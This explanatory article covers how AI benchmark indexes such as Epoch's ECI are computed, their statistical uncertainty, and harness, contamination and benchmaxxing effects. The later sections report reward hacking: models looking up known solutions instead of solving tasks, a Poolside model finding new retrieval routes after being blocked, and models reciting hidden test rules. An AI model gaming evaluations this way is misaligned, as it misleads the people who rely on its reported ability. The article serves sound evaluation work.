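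On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, because C − D is zero. At a capability of 164, the exponent is −1.4 and the expected score is about 80%. At 178, the exponent is −2.8 and the expected score is about 94%. The first 14 points of capability raise the score by 30 percentage points, while the next 14 raise it by 14. The formula therefore accounts for saturation, so a small gain near the top of a benchmark can represent as much progress as a large gain in the middle.

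Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

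Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, since none of them are known in advance. Models that took several tests link those tests to one another, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. For example, suppose that model X took only an old test and scored 50%, model Z took only a new test and also scored 50%, and model Y took both, scoring 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. If both slopes are 0.1, Y is 14 points above the difficulty of the old test and 14 points below that of the new one, so the new test is 28 points harder. X and Z each scored 50%, which means their capabilities match the difficulties of the tests they took, so Z is 28 points more capable than X.

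A faulty result can also affect the scores of other models. If Y had memorised some answers to the old test, the gap in difficulty between the tests would look too large, and so would Z's lead over X. Epoch AI reduces this risk by using many linking models, but that doesn't help if most of them were trained on the same leaked answers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might report only their best results, and relies on the other two sources to limit this bias.

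Although Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If half of the 41 benchmarks tested mathematics, "general capability" would largely mean mathematical ability. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so the ECI leaves out Elo-style ratings, including those based on people's votes on Arena.

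### What does a score of 174 mean?

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at medium reasoning effort) at 150.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is meaningful only relative to these anchors. It is 24 points higher than GPT-5's score, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, this doesn't mean Fable is 16% more capable than GPT-5. The scale also has no maximum.

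An ECI gap is easier to interpret as a difference in benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a five-point ECI lead corresponds to a lead of about 12 percentage points if the weaker model scores 50%, and about two if it scores 95%.

It is disputed whether equal gaps in score mean equal differences in ability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals comes from the modelling assumptions. It compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

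The objection is correct, because one could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them would change. An S-shaped curve is a sensible default, and Ho and colleagues chose it partly because real scores tend to rise in roughly that way. But using it doesn't prove that one ten-point gain is as important as another.

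### How Epoch AI measures the uncertainty

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes a change that took effect on 4 November in how Epoch AI calculates the index. The software now finds a range of plausible values for each model and how probable each one is, instead of a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the model's score, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their positions are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

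The calculation allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it expects less scatter near 0% and 100%. If μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, then:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

A score near 0% or 100% is weaker evidence of a model's capability than one near 50%. Scores near the ends scatter less, but the curve is also flatter there, which matters more. With a slope of 0.1 and noise of five percentage points at the middle, a single score of 50% locates a model's capability to within roughly 2 ECI points either way. The margin is about 3 points for a score of 90% and about 10 for 99%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as allowing for lucky guesses.

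The intervals are often a few points wide. In a table of record-setting models, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, has a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is likely but not certain.

The new method can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are much more useful than a bare ranking. A customer might reasonably ignore GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5, since there is a 28% chance that the order is wrong. But the method treats capability as a single number, so the probabilities don't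 account for the possibility that each model is better at different things.

The noise formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the method because the results depend on this choice. On a test with a slope of 0.1, for example, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 46 points. A model's other results keep its estimate from moving anywhere near that far. But the best models are the most likely to get perfect scores, which give the least information about how good a model is.

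A model's ECI can also change after its release. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 in mid-September to 169 by early November. Bogaart and colleagues wrote that the switch to the new method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new benchmark results probably account for much of the rise. Even a model with no new results can move slightly when Epoch AI adds results for others, because it estimates all the scores together. It is therefore best to compare ECI scores taken on the same day.

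### The standings in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on both indexes when it came out on 9 November, with 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and 174 on the ECI. The previous ECI record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days later, came second on the Artificial Analysis index with about 62. Epoch AI reported that it was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Both indexes therefore rank these two models as the strongest, but they differ on whether Fable had a clear lead. Their agreement on the top two is reassuring because one index uses hand-picked weights and the other uses a statistical fit. However, the indexes aren't fully independent. Both rely heavily on tests of coding, science and mathematics, so neither would reflect a weakness that such tests miss.

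Points on the two scales aren't interchangeable. Fable 5.1 had 49 on the current Artificial Analysis index and 164 on the ECI in September, so its successor gained 16 points on the first and about 10 on the second. Neither number by itself shows whether the improvement is large.

### Is there one general ability?

Both indexes are based on the assumption that it makes sense to add up skills as different as solving physics problems and repairing software. The best argument for this is that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so even tests in different categories mostly agree.

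Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the structure behind this agreement. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it seems to measure general capability.

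A second, much weaker component was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, which is how it got the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

The size of the first component probably somewhat overstates how well one number can summarize the benchmark results. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with values from models that had similar results on other benchmarks, which tends to hide a model's peculiarities. The data also cover several years, during which new models improved on old ones at nearly everything. That alone produces a strong general factor, and it would not weaken much even if models released in the same month had quite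 different strengths.

A single number can also predict results outside the data used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some correlation was inevitable because both capability and time horizons rise with each generation of models, but the combined number still did better than most single benchmarks.

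### Where one number misleads

The same paper found that the formula predicted scores on some benchmarks badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

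Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability only from its results in one field, such as mathematics. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

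These scores can reverse a ranking. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave these figures in September:

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead on the general index but three points behind on software. On a software benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a three-point gap corresponds to a difference of up to about seven percentage points in score. A company that used the general index to choose a coding model would have picked the weaker one, insofar as these tests measure what the company needs.

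The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better on software than expected from their general scores. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

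A weighted average hides such differences just as well. Raschka splits the Artificial Analysis index into its four categories for each model. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Its total would be about 29 if knowledge work counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, and about 23 if science counted for 40% instead, though neither set of weights is obviously wrong.

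The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they demand, have a more general objection to aggregate scores. An aggregate score is a good summary if the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system. That was often true when each AI system had one job, but it isn't true of general-purpose models, whose users each have a different mix of tasks. On this view, the right weights depend on the user, so no single index can be right for everyone.

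Artificial Analysis accepts part of this, warning that its index may not apply directly to every use, but it still calls the index a more useful overall comparison of language models than any other existing metric. An index is a reasonable way to reduce dozens of models to a shortlist. It is much less useful for choosing between the top two, because models a few points apart overall can differ by more than that on particular tasks.

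### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

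The article leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily. But that data might also produce broad improvement, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence.

The article suggests testing the explanations by checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual follows the general factor. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to such a benchmark. Inkling 2 Small nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but was far behind it on ARC-AGI-3. The deep explanation would predict that models with similar scores on familiar tests also get similar scores on a new kind of test. The gap suggests that they don't always, but one pair of models, possibly run in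 different harnesses, can't settle the question.

How far anyone should trust an index beyond its own tests depends on what drives the scores. If it is one underlying ability, a model with an ECI of 174 should also do well at jobs that no benchmark covers. But if developers improve each skill separately, the model may do well only at the kinds of work they trained it for.

### Four abilities instead of one

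An alternative is to give each model several ability scores. This is most clearly needed when people and models are placed on the same scale. Most people find ARC-AGI's early puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single difficulty scale can't rank the two tests correctly for both groups.

A four-axis extension of the ECI, from late August 2026, rates every model and every group of people on four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights that show how much it depends on each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The axes that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis version did.

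It also gives a more informative comparison with people. The best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but lower than experts on abstract puzzles. A single average would hide both results. The lead on scientific knowledge is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests mostly reward breadth of recall and even an expert knows only part of a field.

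The main difficulty is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. That is enough for a rough estimate of one ability but not of four. Some runs of the calculation produced one set of axes and some produced another. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second is awkward because the index is meant to measure whether new models are better.

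Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agent tasks. The axis for older tests is also of little use for today's models, because nobody has run frontier models on the benchmarks that define it. Developers stopped reporting those tests once models saturated them.

New models have the same problem on the ordinary ECI. On release day, a model may have only a handful of results, several of them from its own developer. Many of the older tests are too easy to measure its ability precisely, and few other strong models have been tested on the newest ones. Ho and colleagues think that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks because so few strong models have results on them. The estimates should improve as more models are tested, but by then the new model may no longer be at the frontier.

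Developers have far more data than outsiders. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method, Anthropic has an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic combines this data with Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two datasets, so its internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

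## When is a higher score not a sign of a better model?

An index can't be more accurate than the scores that go into it. A model can outscore its rival by chance, because the tester gave it better software or more time, because its developer trained it for that test, or because it got credit without doing the task. Any of these can produce a gap as large as those between leading models.

### The same model in a different setup

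The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to reproduce the 57.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the model scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a terminal, and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
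| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

Which company is ahead depends on the column. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures and trails it by 6.2 points in Terminus-2. Codex helped the small models most, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models with Codex's tools and weaker models adapt less easily to unfamiliar ones. CAIS doesn't explain the remaining three-point gap between its own Codex result and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used different limits or allowed more internet access, but chance alone could also produce a gap that size.

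The harness doesn't always affect scores this much. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each on SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3's scores stayed within 0.9 points of one another and Kimi K3's within 1.7, while Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. The first two models were close to the ceiling, which leaves little room for differences. The harness had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so changing the harness can reorder models by cost while barely affecting their scores.

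Reasoning effort can matter more than a new model version. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor, reports SWE-bench Multilingual results for two successive Claude models at five effort settings. The agents had no access to the open internet or the projects' later history.

| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
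| Low | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| High | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Xhigh | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Max | 80.5% | 82.0% |

At equal effort, Opus 4.8 scores about two points higher than Opus 4.7. Moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest adds almost eight points. A chart that compared Opus 4.7 at Max with Opus 4.8 at High would show the older model scoring higher.

Limits on time and tokens also lower some models' scores more than others'. In Dan and colleagues' tests, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit. All but 13 of these had already produced a working solution, and those 13 make up roughly two fifths of the model's failures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and struggled to stay within its output limit. The Terminal-Bench team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs,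 and thinks doing so might have helped.

An evaluator can also change these conditions between one model and the next. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified all at once, and scores improved significantly. It retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Otherwise, the upgrade would have accounted for part of the apparent progress that month.

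Hardware can also raise a score, and its effect is easier to overlook. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations, from strict limits on memory and processing power to no limits. It scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the agent succeed with methods that were impossible under tighter limits.

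One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some models first install many standard data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tester who changes the memory limit could therefore change which model wins. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic's staff have also noticed scores varying with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model is slower when it is busy, but they haven't measured this.

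Refusals lower a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability to do the task. On a benchmark with 66 tasks, each task that a model always refuses lowers its score by 1.5 points. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and then reviews them by hand, but this doesn't help if every service that offers the model blocks the question. It says refusals don't materially affect its own scores, but they can materially affect scores elsewhere. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam. Whether a refusal should count against a model depends on the reader, because it is as bad as a mistake for a biologist who needs the answer but doesn't affect an accountant.

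### How large does a lead have to be?

Even with identical setups, a score contains some luck. The standard error is the usual measure of this, and a score will normally fall within two standard errors of the value that a very large number of similar tasks would give. For a benchmark with n tasks and k runs of each:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / (n × k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Here p is the model's score as a fraction, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, a model that succeeds at a task once is no more likely to succeed at it again than at any other task. If ρ is 1, all runs of a task have the same result.

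Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. For a model that scores 50%, the two extremes are:

ρ = 0: √(0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

ρ = 1: √(0.25 / 66) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points

In the second case, the repeats add no information, so the benchmark is only as precise as 66 single attempts. The true figure is probably closer to the second, since repeated runs in METR's data agreed 83% of the time.

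Both scores in a comparison between two models contain error. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one score, and a lead must be about twice the standard error of the gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. The required lead is about 10 points if runs are independent and 17 if they always give the same result. The second figure is somewhat too strict, because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to do badly on the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the 17 points fall to about 12. The top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November were about three points apart, so their scores don't establish which is best.

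These figures describe how well 66 tasks represent all the similar tasks that somebody could have written. Whether the order would change if Artificial Analysis reran the same 66 is a narrower question. Even if every run gave the same scores, a three-point lead wouldn't show that the leader was better at terminal work in general, because replacing two or three of the tasks with different ones could have reversed it.

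Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when models rerun the same tasks. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two settings of temperature (which controls how random a model's choice of words is), ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model averaged 31.4%, with scores ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, because small differences remain in how the computers carry out the calculations. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

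A developer could gain a few points without improving its model by running a test several times and publishing the best result, much as private testing of variants could raise a score on Arena. Even if the developer runs the test only once, a two-point improvement may not be real.

Adding tasks to a benchmark makes a small lead more convincing, but only slowly. A benchmark would need about 2,100 tasks to make a three-point lead convincing when scores are near 50%, assuming one run per task and unrelated errors. Few agent tests have close to that many, because long tasks are expensive to write and run. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests in its index only once, including AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks. Combining nine tests reduces the effect of luck on the total, but a one-point lead on the index is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

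Readers seldom get the information to judge whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bjarnason and colleagues add that papers on agents too often rely on one run and too rarely state how many runs they used. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, by contrast, includes a 95% margin for every model. In an early version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%. With 730 problems, each score has a margin of about 3.6 points, so the two were effectively tied. GPT-5, at 36.3%, was clearly behind both.

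Error bars account only for random variation. They don't widen when the tester picks an unsuitable harness, and more runs won't correct a score that is too high because the model was trained on the test questions.

### Training for the test

Developers know how to raise a model's score on a chosen benchmark. Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that doing so is expensive, but that the steps are much clearer than those for creating a meaningful benchmark. This practice is usually called benchmaxxing. A developer might train on thousands of similar tasks or teach the model the habits that a particular grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing from contamination, which it calls benchleaking.

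Benchmaxxing is hard to separate from real improvement, because practice on similar tasks can teach a useful skill. The best check is whether the gain carries over to tasks the developer couldn't have prepared for. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 private tasks drawn from start-ups' commercial code. In 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement reported that GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. The ranking also reversed, though a three-point lead on 276 tasks could be luck. Business code may be harder than open-source code, so familiarity probably explains only part of the drop.

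MaxxBench reduces that problem by keeping the tasks nearly the same. Lo and Lo built it from 89 DeepSWE tasks by changing a requirement or some of the starting code, then updating the tests to match. One kind of change just requires lowercase file names. DeepSWE should be hard to memorise because, as Epoch AI notes, the people who wrote its tasks never added the solutions to the public projects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

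Those are big drops for small changes, and the most natural explanation is that both models had overfit to the original tasks, which inflated their scores. But some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so even a model that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE might have lost a few points. Kimi still led on the modified tasks, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

Comparing scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark gives a rougher indication of whether models were trained for the old one. When Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while the model SWE-2, which had been less than five points behind it, lost 26. Training aimed at the older version could explain this difference, but so could the new version's greater difficulty, since a harder test spreads models' scores further apart.

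### When a model has seen the test

Score drops are indirect evidence that a model saw a test during training. It is more direct evidence when a model can reproduce hidden parts of the test. OpenAI, for example, found that models could recite coding fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

The strongest recent evidence about a leading agent concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't limit the ranges of the four voices, but the hidden tests do. When researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the tests. Anyone trained in harmony could roughly guess a soprano's range, so this example alone doesn't prove that the model had seen the tests.

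The comparison with the previous model is more persuasive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a model judge to look for hidden rules that appeared in an agent's reasoning but in neither its instructions nor anything it had read during the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on one. When the models were asked to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks and K3 for 6. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. K3.1 kept following the original rule, whereas a model that was inferring sensible requirements from the task would have adapted.

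Neither result shows how many points the model gained. But the model led second place by only four successful attempts out of 198, and knowing the hidden rules on two tasks could have produced those four.

The same paper found much heavier leakage in a base model, which is a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave four open-weight base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let them continue writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old programming test, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

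To estimate how much the leaks mattered, the researchers gave zero credit for every leaked question and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last. It is harsh, because the model would certainly have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It also misses some leaks, since it counts only exact copies of a question and its answer. Most of these 20 tests are too old to appear in frontier launch tables, so the result is of little use for judging November's leading models. It is more useful to researchers choosing an open-weight model to build on.

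### Credit without doing the task

A model can also get a higher score by finding the answer during the test, or by satisfying the grader without completing the work. Evaluators often find this, though the rate varies widely. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known solution instead of working it out. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 5% of its runs. The models and instructions differed, and Jain notes that this behavior became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

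An evaluator can correct a score in two main ways, by giving zero to every attempt that used a forbidden method or by blocking the method and rerunning the test. The results can be very different. Opus 4.8 originally scored 87.1%, then 73.0% after Cursor blocked access to the solutions. Failing the 63% of its successes that relied on looked-up solutions would have left it with about 32%. The rerun is the better estimate of ability, because the model could evidently solve about three quarters of the looked-up tasks on its own. Zero credit makes sense when the instructions prohibit looking up answers and the benchmark is also meant to test whether an agent follows instructions.

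Rerunning a benchmark introduces some noise, but that noise should change results in both directions. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel repair of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 of its failures into successes.

Unintended solutions can also make a new model look like a larger advance than it is. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under ordinary conditions and by 6.0 points with the solutions blocked. More than half of the apparent improvement came from the newer model being better at finding answers, or more inclined to look for them. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark. But its report is more believable because its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

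A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug should use it, and a test of everyday usefulness might reward a model for doing the same. But a score that includes looked-up solutions is misleading when people read it as a measure of how well the model solves problems that have no existing solution.

Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks can reveal early that a higher score on one of them is misleading. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, described a model in training at the AI developer Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend. The new score, about 64%, would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not changed, and found that it was retrieving the reference solutions. After the team blocked that method,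 the model found other ways to retrieve them.

### Are private tests the answer?

Keeping a test private makes it much harder to train on the answers or look them up. A developer can still train on similar tasks, and it receives the questions whenever an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own service. The evaluator then relies on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

The larger problem is that nobody outside Scale AI can audit SWE-bench Pro's private tasks the way OpenAI audited the public ones. OpenAI reported that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task its automatic filter had flagged. Outsiders can't check whether the private tasks are any better.

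An unchecked benchmark score can be far wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. One was CritPt, whose solutions Artificial Analysis counted in September among the private data in its index. GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 32.3% on the full test, but it scored over 87% on the questions the experts kept after correcting some of the answers and adding missing assumptions. Those questions may have been easier than the ones removed, so the model's score on a fully corrected test is unknown, but it would be badly misleading to treat 32% as the limit of its ability in physics.

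Such faults don't necessarily change which model is ahead, as Buchanan and colleagues found when they repaired Terminal-Bench, but they can change the order of the leaders when scores are close. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* recalculated the leading results on SWE-bench Verified, counting the failures it attributed to over-strict tests as successes. The top agent dropped to third, and one from the software company Atlassian rose from sixth to second.

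Private tests are harder for developers to train on, while public tests make it easier for outsiders to find the benchmark makers' mistakes. The best compromise is probably to keep the tasks private but publish evidence about their quality. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any requirements that only the tests contain, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Owners could also let independent experts inspect the tasks in confidence, and publish the tasks once the test is retired. None of this would take much work compared with writing the tasks.

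### One harness for all, or each model in its own?

Developers often publish scores with so little detail that readers can't tell what produced them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at four launches in one week of September. Going by the published tables, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted that conclusion because the companies said very little about their harnesses, prompts and tools.

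Running every model in one harness removes that doubt but introduces another, because no harness is neutral. In CAIS's results, GPT-5.4 nano scored almost 15 points lower in Terminus-2, which gives every model the same plain terminal, than in Codex. A customer who uses OpenAI's models through Codex would learn more from the Codex score, while a company building its own software around a model might learn more from the Terminus-2 score, because its product won't include Codex.

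Evaluators can avoid the choice by publishing both scores with clear labels, as ARC Prize did with its two setups for GPT-6 Astra. That doubles the cost of testing, a serious objection for a benchmark that costs thousands of dollars to run. A cheaper check is to run two or three models in both kinds of harness and see whether their ranking changes.

Hardware and time limits are easier to deal with, because they can be made generous enough that they no longer affect the score. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that left the results unchanged. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, although the eight-hour limit makes the test less informative about speed.

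### Checking a claimed lead

- Find the date, the benchmark version and the tester. If the two scores come from different testers, look for an evaluator that ran both models.
- Compare the harness, reasoning effort and limits on time and tokens. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent tests unless the setups are known to match.
- Look up the number of tasks. Near a score of 50%, a lead of less than about 10 points means little on a 66-task test. With one run of 700 tasks, the threshold is about 5 points.
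- See whether the lead also appears on a private, modified or newly written test of the same skill. A small lead that recurs on several independent tests is better evidence than a large lead on one.
- Check whether the tester looked for copied answers and other unintended solutions, and whether it reran those tasks or marked them as failures.
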